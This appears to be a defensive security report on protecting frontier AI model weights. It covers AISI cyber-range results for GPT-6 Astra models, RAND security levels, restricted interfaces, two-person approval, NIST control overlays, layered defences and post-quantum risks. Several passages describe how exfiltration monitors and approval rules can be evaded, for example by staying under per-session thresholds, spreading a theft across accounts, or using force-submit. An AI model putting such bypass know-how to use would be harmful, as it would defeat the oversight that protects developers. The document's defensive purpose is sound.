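AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

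Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately administered Windows networks for its offices, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started on a separate machine, without a login, and had to recover a scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password.

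The models received only this goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated fault cut short one more run.

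These runs cost less than the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 attacker, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took less than a day. The nearest entry in RAND's table is turning a foothold into wider access, which scores 2 for an amateur against a company with only basic security. GPT-6.2 Astra did something similar against stronger protections in all 12 attempts. That is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. But even a 78 per cent success rate would score 4 on RAND's scale.

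The test does not show that any amateur can now do this, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and an ordinary customer could not buy the same performance. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result is weak evidence about initial entry. However, RAND gave even amateurs a 3 for social engineering and for exposed credentials, so initial entry is often not the hard part against a company with basic security.

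Detection is a bigger gap in the evidence, because Zero Energy had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to alerts. At a real company, 15 hours of experiments on internal systems would give a competent team many chances to notice and cut off the intruder. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's software was last updated before September 2026, and it had no cloud identity service or real users. The models also only had to recover one password hash, whereas someone stealing model weights would have to move terabytes out of the building unnoticed.

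Other limits of the test may lead it to understate what attackers can do. AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

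Tests on real products also suggest that zero-days have become easier to find. The security company Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

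Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that threshold is by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model that can do this would give its user something close to zero-days at scale, a capability on which RAND scored amateurs 1 and criminals 2.

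There is less evidence from real attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. During security evaluations over the summer, models from four developers had reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting such attacks.

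If skill becomes easier to acquire, RAND's classes also become harder to apply, because they are based on expertise, staff and money growing together. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of real attacks that used AI and found patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication indicates how dangerous they are. An amateur with a capable model may have OC3's hacking skill without its bribes and inside contacts, and would still lack a state's wiretaps and legal cover.

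A developer that uses the 2024 table should therefore raise the OC1 and OC2 scores for zero-days, known flaws and turning a foothold into wider access. It has less reason to change the scores for armed break-ins or wiretaps. The safeguards that AISI switched off offer only temporary protection, because open-weight models with comparable skills may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Criminals could then run those models on their own machines.

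## Setting the baseline against criminals and insiders

SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, is a sensible target for a frontier developer's first year of security work. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes every measure in SL1 and SL2, so a team begins by checking which of those it already has. According to RAND, many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place.

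### What each of the first three levels adds

SL1 consists mostly of ordinary good practice and commercial products: guarded cloud data centres, a firewall, antivirus software, multi-factor authentication and basic training for new staff. RAND advised companies at this stage against building their own security tools, because home-made tools are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. At SL3, building some tools on top of established products becomes worthwhile.

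SL2 means applying good security practice across the whole company and moving model weights off laptops. Its threat model excludes insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

At SL3, the team assumes that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as a valid login, an unknown software flaw or better knowledge of the system than its developers have. It therefore cuts back everything an attacker could reach. SL3 also adds an insider threat programme, a second independent layer of defence and much harsher red-team tests.

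| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Mainly in cloud data centres | On servers only; the team blocks stray copies or searches for them | In a few centrally managed places, on machines with no less-secure uses |
| Encryption | At least 128-bit | At least 256-bit, with all keys in a key management system | As SL2, with the keys also on dedicated machines |
| People with access | Relevant groups of employees | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys | Capped numbers, working through restricted interfaces |
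| Deadline for software updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Seven days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | Two days and seven days for critical security updates |
| Records | Which account opened the weights, and when | All sensitive interactions, in a log that nobody can edit | As SL2, with people sampling the log and software looking for anomalies |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | A qualified team on call day and night | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger |

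The staffing rule starts to depend on company size at 480 employees. A developer with 3,000 would need a security team of 150.

The update deadlines may need to be shorter than they were in 2024. A published fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break through AISI's hardened test network. A week is a long time to leave a production system unpatched if an attacker has similar tools.

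### Why the fundamentals come first

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important. Other measures rely on these foundations. A team can't monitor a server it doesn't know about, and it can't withdraw someone's access if half the company's systems keep their own lists of users.

The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones provide the most protection, so it is risky to pick a few impressive measures and skip the rest. For SL2, RAND advised teams to start with the most common attack vectors and make sure email security, password rules and multifactor authentication work correctly.

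One foundation is "zero trust", which means checking every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a maturity scale for it. RAND ties SL1 to the scale's "Traditional" stage, SL2 to "Initial" and SL3 to "Advanced", so a developer can keep improving the same system as it moves up the levels.

### Gathering the copies

The first year's work should start with a search for copies of the model weights, because a team can't restrict access to a copy it hasn't found, and a restricted interface is useless if people can open the file directly. The search should cover research servers, cloud accounts, backups, laptops and the checkpoints saved during training runs. For each copy, the team records the location, the purpose and the person responsible, then moves the copy to a managed system or deletes it.

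RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of its 2026 security guide, lists storing weights on secure servers as a basic control because it reduces their exposure to theft and tampering. The RAND benchmark for SL3 goes further by restricting copies. It allows separate copies for training, research and production, but researchers cannot make another one themselves. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the company keeps a record of them.

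This step has failed if a search finds weights that are missing from the register. For example, if the register lists six copies of 1.5 terabytes each, the storage systems should hold 9 terabytes of weights. If they hold 12, two copies are unaccounted for. A compressed copy may differ from the original in both size and digital fingerprint, so the team also has to investigate large unexplained files.

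### Cutting access and narrowing the interfaces

Once the team knows where the weights are, it lists every account that can read them, including those of administrators and automated programs. It then asks what each person needs the weights for and removes direct access from everyone who can work without it.

At SL3, RAND caps how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights if the system limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. No outside service has access, and all permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Signs of failure include accounts that still work after their owners leave, permissions nobody has used for months, and an access list that grows after every project.

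Everyone with access, including people the company trusts, then works through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three options.

Under the first, users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, they send in text and receive the model's output. For fine-tuning, researchers can send data through the model and receive the results from its final layer, then send back corrections and receive the corresponding corrections to the inputs. In both cases, the weights stay inside. The functions need careful review because even one that looks harmless, such as a function that returns a single weight by its position, can leak the whole model if someone calls it once for each weight.

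The second option lets researchers run any code they like but limits the total output, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year across all users. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, a thief using one account would need more than 83 years to take the whole terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could export 600 gigabytes in a year, 60 times the overall limit. The system therefore needs to enforce a limit on the total as well as individual quotas.

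The limit should also reflect the size of a usable copy, which can be much smaller than the original. Models still work reasonably well at four bits per weight, so if the original uses 16, a thief needs only a quarter of the data. RAND advises developers to assume that a usable copy is at least ten times smaller than the original. The one-terabyte model then counts as 100 gigabytes, and the 1 per cent limit falls to one gigabyte a year.

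The third option gives engineers complete freedom on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. This suits research that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

Many existing workflows don't fit any of the three options. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability research read the full weights, so a developer has to rewrite them, move the work to the isolated room or leave a security gap. A growing list of exemptions usually means that researchers can't do their jobs through the interfaces, and each exemption gives an attacker another way in.

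### Requiring two people and watching what they do

An interface protects the weights only if nobody has tampered with its code, so RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code and security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. The approval rule also needs safeguards against being bypassed, because some code systems have a "force submit" feature that skips approval, and anyone who can edit the files directly can avoid the approval system entirely.

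The team can detect such bypasses by comparing the software in use with a protected reference copy, known as a gold image. A difference without two matching approvals may be an honest mistake or a break-in, and the team has to correct it either way. Approvals that arrive seconds after each request suggest that the second person isn't reading the changes. An attacker could also take over two employees' computers and use one to approve a request from the other overnight. SL4 addresses this with a delay of at least 24 hours between a proposed change to the interface code and its approval, so that more people have a chance to see it.

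Logging begins at SL1, but it becomes much more useful once all access runs through a few interfaces. At SL3, staff read samples of the traffic in both directions, while software flags sudden increases in volume, long connections and large outputs that no human could read. The software has to add up activity across sessions and users. Otherwise, if an alarm goes off at 100 megabytes per session, a thief can take 90 megabytes at a time or spread the theft over ten accounts.

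A log that shows no suspicious access could mean that none occurred or that the logging has broken. The team can test the logging by opening the weights harmlessly and without warning, then checking whether the event appears and whether anyone asks about it. The team can also plant a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. RAND includes honeypots in SL3, though it acknowledges that many experts consider them ineffective. Telling employees that the company monitors access to the weights takes little effort and may deter some of them.

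### How many people may have access

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights cannot be secure unless a developer drastically cuts that number, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile.

The risk of insider theft rises with the number of people who have access. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18 per cent in a group of 20 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. If a theft requires two people, the attacker needs at least two agents, and the chance of having them falls to under 2 per cent in the group of 20 and 26 per cent in the group of 100. The benefit of a two-person rule is probably smaller in practice, since a spy agency that has recruited one employee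 may recruit another, and an insider can deceive a colleague or steal a password.

RAND responds that tighter interfaces greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. A researcher who can extract only a small amount of data each month is far less dangerous than one who can copy the file, even though both have "access". RAND's caps reflect this difference, with a limit of 20 for people who can make copies, which is close to what the stricter experts wanted, and 100 for people whose output the system restricts.

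This reply holds only if the interface is secure. If it has a serious flaw, any of the 100 users could steal a copy, as could anyone who has taken over one of their computers. A developer therefore has reason to limit the number of interface users too, but the number of people who could take a usable copy without anyone else's help matters most. A company with 15 such people is in a worse position than a company that has none and gives 100 people access through a restricted interface.

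### Drawing controls from government catalogues

RAND and the SL5 Task Force turned to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls, because a measure such as "multiparty authorization" is clear enough for planning but too vague for an assessor to check. US federal agencies generally follow a NIST risk management process that draws its controls from this catalogue, according to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

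The catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, sorts controls into families such as access control, audit and contingency planning. Many controls have numbered enhancements that make them stronger or more specific. For example, AC-3(2) is the second enhancement of the third control in the access control family. Many controls also have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a list. No organisation needs every control, so agencies start from a baseline, a ready-made selection for systems of a certain importance.

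An overlay can fill in the blanks and add guidance while leaving the original text unchanged. In slides for a May working session, NIST (2026) says its staff make an overlay by defining a use case, carrying out an illustrative risk assessment, choosing and tailoring controls to match the risks, and looking for risks that the existing controls don't cover.

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing the SL5 draft as an overlay. High-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and have tested it in practice, companies that follow it can adopt the additions easily, and readers can see at once what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline, the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. It adds that developers should document where SP 800-53 fits AI hardware badly, for instance in the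 fast links between AI chips.

NIST is preparing its own overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including security controls for AI developers. (The name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In January, NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, and it plans to publish the first volumes between 2026 and early 2027. A frontier developer that waited for the developer overlay could lose most of its first year.

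Several other government schemes derive from the same catalogue, and the playbooks refer to them as well.

| Scheme | Who uses it | Relation to SP 800-53 | Place in the playbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems | A shorter set of requirements derived from the catalogue | SL3 |
| CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Defence contractors that face persistent, skilled attackers | SP 800-171 plus stronger requirements from its companion, SP 800-172, with a formal assessment | SL3 |
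| FedRAMP High | Providers of cloud services for sensitive unclassified federal work | A large selection of the catalogue's controls, with continuous monitoring | SL4 |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud providers that handle secret US defence information | FedRAMP High plus further rules for classified systems | Starting point for SL5 |

RAND borrows the measures from these schemes but doesn't require the certificates. A developer at SL4, for instance, needs controls equivalent to FedRAMP High but not FedRAMP approval. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes Impact Level 6 as four sets of rules in a fixed order: FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the rules for national security systems), an overlay for classified information, and FedRAMP+. Where two sets conflict, the later one applies.

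These schemes protect government information, so meeting one doesn't prove that a developer has protected its weights. A contractor can satisfy SP 800-171 on the systems that hold government files while its researchers keep model weights somewhere else. The developer first has to decide which systems the controls apply to, which depends on where the search for copies finds weights.

### Dual authorisation, from base text to AI guidance

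The base text of AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for privileged commands or other actions that it specifies. In its discussion, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, NIST explains that two authorised people must approve the action, which reduces the risk from insiders. NIST adds that organisations should consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and should consider the danger of delay where public safety or the environment requires an immediate response.

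The SL5 draft adds guidance telling AI developers to concentrate two-person control on operations that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must come from the draft's most thoroughly vetted category of staff. The draft justifies the control partly on the grounds that a company can't investigate its employees as a government can.

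The draft leaves the blank for the developer to fill in. A developer working towards SL3 could list five actions: making a full copy of the weights, changing the interface code, giving someone direct access, exporting a decryption key and altering the log settings. It should not list cutting off a suspected intruder, because waiting for a second person could give the intruder time to finish. Restoring the account afterwards can require two people.

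Developers can enforce a two-person rule with an approval workflow or with cryptography. In a workflow, software checks that two people have agreed before carrying out an action, so an administrator who can alter that software may be able to defeat the rule. The cryptographic approach, split knowledge, ensures that neither person has the whole key. To split a key *K*, the system generates a random bit string *R* of the same length. One person receives *R* and the other receives *K* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Each part alone looks random, but combining them restores the key, because *R* ⊕ (*K* ⊕ *R*) = *K*. If either person loses their part, the key is lost, so developers may prefer schemes in which any two of five people can restore it. The machine that combines the parts briefly holds the whole key, so it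 needs protection too.

An assessor can now test the control by trying each listed action with one account, then with an emergency account, and checking a sample of past actions for two separate approvals. If any attempt succeeds with only one person, the developer has not met the control.

One of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, is to separate people's duties so that nobody can do harm without an accomplice. That can mean giving people different jobs without having two of them approve the same action. The stronger SP 800-172 calls for dual authorisation of critical or sensitive operations, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. The main catalogue also has dual-authorisation enhancements for audit records, AU-9(5), and system changes, CM-5(4). A developer that adopts only AC-3(2) should make sure its list of actions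 that need two approvals covers both, or one person could make a forbidden change and then delete the evidence.

### RAND's SL3 framework

In August 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which applies the same approach to the whole level. Its 262 controls address 31 attack vectors with high feasibility, and RAND designed them for a developer to introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

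The 2026 framework is designed to stop the same attackers as the 2024 benchmark, but its format is different. The overview tables for the benchmark's first three levels list roughly 100 measures of very different sizes. One is to make screens lock after a period of inactivity, and another is to implement every requirement in SP 800-171. The 2026 framework replaces these with a standardised set of controls from a single catalogue, which makes it easier for a company to assign each control to someone, track its progress and compare its results with another developer's.

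The list of threats may have changed too. Under the 2024 scores, 29 of the 38 attack vectors were feasible for criminals and insiders, so the new framework's 31 vectors cannot be exactly the same set.

A developer would have to complete about one control every working day to finish all 262 in a year, or two a day to finish in six months. A company with mature SL2 security will already meet many of them, but one that is still finding copies of its weights on laptops will not. The most disruptive work is likely to be rebuilding research tools around restricted interfaces, because every team that uses the weights has to change how it works. The number of finished controls is therefore a poor measure of progress, since a developer could complete most of them on schedule and still leave its main weakness unfixed.

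NIST (2026) put RAND's SL3 standard on the programme of a July workshop on AI data centres, in the same session as the SL5 overlay and a data centre framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Inclusion does not imply endorsement, but a developer that adopts the SP 800-53 format now will probably find it easier to adapt to later government guidance.

### Work that has to start in parallel

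RAND's rule is to finish one level before investing in the next, except for measures that take years. The SL5 draft covers those measures. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they warn that nobody can add such measures at short notice.

Suppose a developer starts in January 2027, needs a year to reach SL3 and three years to plan and construct a secure building. If it waits for SL3 before starting the building, it will finish at the end of 2030. If it does both at once, it will finish at the end of 2029, just within the task force's target.

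AI chips require an even earlier start in some respects, because their security features take years to develop and a customer can influence them only while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. During its first year, a developer should therefore tell its suppliers what it needs, choose sites that it could later secure and begin setting up a more thorough vetting process. Much of this work falls to procurement, construction and personnel staff, so it need not take many engineers away from the search for copies. The exception covers only measures with long lead times, since a control that can be installed in a few weeks adds little until the developer's basic systems work.

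## Layering defences so that one failure is not enough

Any measure in the SL3 baseline can fail if an administrator misconfigures it or an attacker exploits a zero-day vulnerability that no update fixes yet. Defence in depth means protecting an asset with several independent layers, so that an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the next.

RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers and red teams therefore test each layer on its own, and RAND treats the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security, even if another layer would have stopped the attack. A firewall in front of a server that trusts all the traffic it receives is only one layer, because the server has no defence of its own.

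### What makes two layers independent

A developer might protect its weights with a restricted interface on the servers and a separate network device that caps how much data can leave. To test each defence separately, a tester first takes full control of the servers and tries to get a copy of the weights past the cap. The tester then restores the servers, switches off the cap and tries to extract the weights through the interface. If both attempts fail, the developer has good evidence that each defence works when the other fails. But if one administrator's account can reconfigure both, an attacker who steals that login can disable both, so they are effectively a single layer.

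| What two layers may share | How one failure defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A tampered update reaches both products | Buy from different manufacturers |
| Code | Both products contain the same flawed library | Compare their lists of software components |
| Administrators | One bribed or deceived person changes both settings | Use separate teams with no overlapping permissions |
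| Keys | One stolen key unlocks both | Use different keys, in different key stores |
| Location | One intruder reaches the encrypted file and the machine with its key | Use separate rooms or buildings |

Code shared between defences is easy to miss. Many companies' products include OpenSSL, a software library that encrypts internet connections. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years. Attackers reportedly exploited one OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, for months before it was disclosed in 2014. A developer using security products from two companies could have been exposed through both if each contained the affected version.

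Some of the baseline measures also create shared dependencies. RAND recommends single sign-on at SL1 because it reduces the number of ways to log in, but a flaw in the sign-on service can give an attacker access to every system behind it. A tool that installs updates on every machine has the same weakness. A developer can keep these tools for ordinary work and give at least one layer of defence around the weights its own accounts and update process.

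### Two, four and eight layers

RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two layers are meant to withstand an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day or a novel method. RAND expects attackers at SL4 to have many zero-days, and those at SL5 to produce zero-days and unexpected solutions at a high pace. It does not specify the eight layers or give a calculation for the numbers, so the doubling at each level is a rule of thumb.

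Extra layers can help by making it less likely that every defence fails at once. If each layer fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others, two layers fail together with probability 0.2² = 0.04, four with probability 0.0016, and eight with probability about 0.0000026. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such layers fail.

The 0.2 also depends on the attacker. Suppose each zero-day an attacker holds has a 2 per cent chance of defeating any given layer. An attacker with two zero-days gets through one layer about 4 per cent of the time and two layers about 0.16 per cent. An attacker with 50 gets through one layer 64 per cent of the time, two layers 40 per cent, four layers 16 per cent and eight layers 2.7 per cent. Eight layers protect only slightly better against the second attacker than one layer does against the first.

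Two layers may no longer be enough at SL3. RAND chose that number in 2024 for attackers with occasional access to zero-days, and AI models have since become much better at finding them. If criminals can now get many zero-days at once, a developer may need three or four layers to defend against them.

These figures assume that the layers fail independently. The next calculation adds a 5 per cent chance of a shared cause that defeats every layer, such as a stolen administrator account. If *c* is the probability of the shared cause, *p* the probability that a layer fails on its own and *n* the number of layers, the total probability of failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

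| Layers | Total failure, no shared cause | Total failure, 5 per cent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.15% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 5.0002% |

If a shared cause defeats every layer 5 per cent of the time, the total failure rate can never fall below 5 per cent, however many layers the developer adds. Going from four layers to eight reduces it by only about 0.15 percentage points. Two layers with a 1 per cent shared cause fail together 4.96 per cent of the time, slightly less often than eight layers with a 5 per cent shared cause. Once a developer has a few layers, it usually gains more from finding out what they have in common than from adding another.

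### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies this principle to the links between a developer's secure sites. It requires at least two inline network encryptors in series at each connection, from different manufacturers. Each encryptor scrambles all the data passing through it, so the second encrypts what the first has already encrypted, and a matching pair at the other site reverses both steps. An attacker who breaks the outer encryption finds only more encrypted data. The requirement follows the "Rule of Two" in the US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for protecting classified information with commercial products.

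Using two suppliers protects against flaws in one company's firmware, hardware design, key management or handling of network protocols. The developer also has to give each supplier's devices separate administrators and separate keys, because using two suppliers does not ensure this by itself.

The two devices may also rely on the same mathematics. The draft requires each encryptor to use a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of the US federal standard FIPS 140-3. Validated modules use government-approved algorithms, and two competing manufacturers could easily choose the same ones. A mathematical discovery that broke a shared algorithm would defeat both devices, even if neither company had made a mistake. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

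### The December 2026 encryption warning

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint warning about discoveries that could affect many security systems at once. They wrote that AI companies had told them of new findings that affect how secure some of today's encryption is, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies did not identify the affected systems. They expected AI capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

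In a separate announcement, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

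The main concern is public-key cryptography, which lets two machines agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a recipient check who signed a piece of software. Its most common forms are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him and advised people to assume that anything using either is affected. Gongora relays that advice in *Digital security* but notes that a break using conventional computers remains unconfirmed. Experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

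The NSA's guidance is also hard to reconcile with the idea that someone can practically break RSA at all sizes. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade. It tells operators to remove several other methods without declaring them broken, and it keeps the lattice-based standards. Prince's assumption is therefore sensible for planning, but the official statements don't establish that it is true.

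Encryption that uses the same secret key to lock and unlock a file appears to be safe for now. Stern's (2026) March list of the NSA's approved algorithms included AES-256 for this purpose. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that in December the NSA again told operators to prioritise that suite. The agency knew of the new discoveries by then, so its continued reliance on AES-256 is good evidence that the discoveries don't threaten it.

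### What a break would mean for encrypted weights

Strong AES-256 encryption does not protect a file of model weights if an attacker can get the key. When a developer sends weights between sites, the machines typically use public-key cryptography to agree on a short secret key, then encrypt the file with that key. An attacker who has recorded the whole exchange and can break the key agreement can recover the key and decrypt the file without attacking AES. A stored file is vulnerable in the same way if the developer used RSA or elliptic curves to encrypt its key.

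Public-key cryptography also underlies measures that look like separate layers. The table shows what could happen to a typical system if attackers had a practical way to break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

| Layer | Effect of the break | What could still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors in series | Attackers read the traffic if both devices use vulnerable key agreement | A device using secret keys that staff delivered by hand |
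| Log-in with a hardware security key | Attackers imitate the employee's key | Controls on entry to an isolated room |
| Only signed software may run | Attackers forge the signature | Comparison with a protected reference copy |
| Encrypted storage | Attackers unlock the file's key if a vulnerable method protects it | AES-256 with a key that never leaves secure hardware |
| Physical cap on output | No direct effect | The cap itself |

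A developer therefore needs an inventory of where its systems use each algorithm, as well as its register of weight copies. The inventory should include log-in tools and software updates, because a forged signature can let an attacker replace the code that enforces other layers.

Developers also have to consider encrypted data that attackers have already copied, because upgrading a link protects only future transfers. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) reports that some experts see a significant chance that quantum computers able to break today's public-key cryptography will appear between 2029 and 2031. By then, weights recorded in December 2026 would be at least two years old, and the cost of matching the model would have fallen to about an eighth if it keeps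 halving every eight months. Delayed decryption is therefore less damaging for most weights than for state secrets that stay sensitive for decades. This would no longer hold if AI finds, within months, a way to break the encryption on ordinary computers.

Replacing the cryptography will be slow. A NIST cryptographer told The Korea Times that past transitions took 10 to 15 years. MeriTalk reports that the NSA particularly emphasised firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which devices use to check their own software, because they can be impossible to update after purchase. A developer has to specify post-quantum protection when ordering equipment for an SL5 facility in 2028 or 2029. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring any system that cannot be fixed at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

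Moving every layer to the same new algorithm would create another shared cause of failure. ML-KEM handles key agreement and ML-DSA handles signatures, but both depend on structured lattices. The NSA's suite also includes LMS and XMSS, two signature methods for software and firmware that rely on hash functions (which compute short fingerprints of data) instead of lattices. A developer could use one of these for firmware and use hand-delivered secret keys in one of its two encryptors. Some layers would then remain secure after an advance in attacks on lattices. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends more on being able to replace algorithms than on trusting any particular one. Replacing them requires equipment with spare memory and processing power, and a tested way to make the change.

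### Where extra layers stop helping

A layer of defence protects only the attack routes it covers. RAND warns that more investment against one category of attack, such as unauthorised code, does not compensate for gaps in another, such as physical access or bribery. Suppose a thief can try a network route with four layers and an insider route with one, and each layer again fails with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 20.1 per cent. Adding four layers to the network route reduces that only to 20.0 per cent, while adding one to the insider route reduces it to about 4.2 per cent. A developer that reports how many layers it has should therefore give the number on its weakest route.

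A thief who finds an unguarded copy bypasses all the layers around the main copy, including its guards, interface and output cap. Encryption can help because it stays with the file when someone copies it. RAND's SL2 benchmark also requires authentication for decryption, so a stray encrypted copy remains protected as long as the key isn't stored beside it.

Additional layers can also introduce weaknesses. NIST cautions, in a discussion that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, that more diverse technology adds complexity and management work, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. For example, a monitoring program with administrator rights on every machine gives an attacker one more program to exploit. In the earlier example, if adding a fifth layer raised the chance of a shared failure from 5 to 6 per cent, the total chance of failure would rise from 5.15 to 6.03 per cent.

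More layers can also make a system less reliable. A secure encryptor should block its connection when it breaks down, so two in series stop all traffic if either one fails. If each is out of service for nine hours a year at different times, the link is down for 18 hours. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question. An engineer under pressure to restore service may be tempted to bypass the broken encryptor with a cable, so the developer needs an approved spare and a repair procedure that keeps both layers in place.

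## Isolating the model weights

The draft SL5 standard puts a developer's most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet, with their weights in a smaller, stricter area inside it. Thiergart and colleagues call this inner area a weight enclave. The only other systems in it are the few that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. Even if an attacker gets into the enclave, the design should keep a usable copy of the weights from getting out.

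### The network from the outside in

The outer boundary is an air gap, which here means that no machine on the protected network can reach the internet. The network can still cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, joined by encrypted links.

A top-priority state operation would probably get across an air gap, so the draft adds stricter rules for the enclaves.

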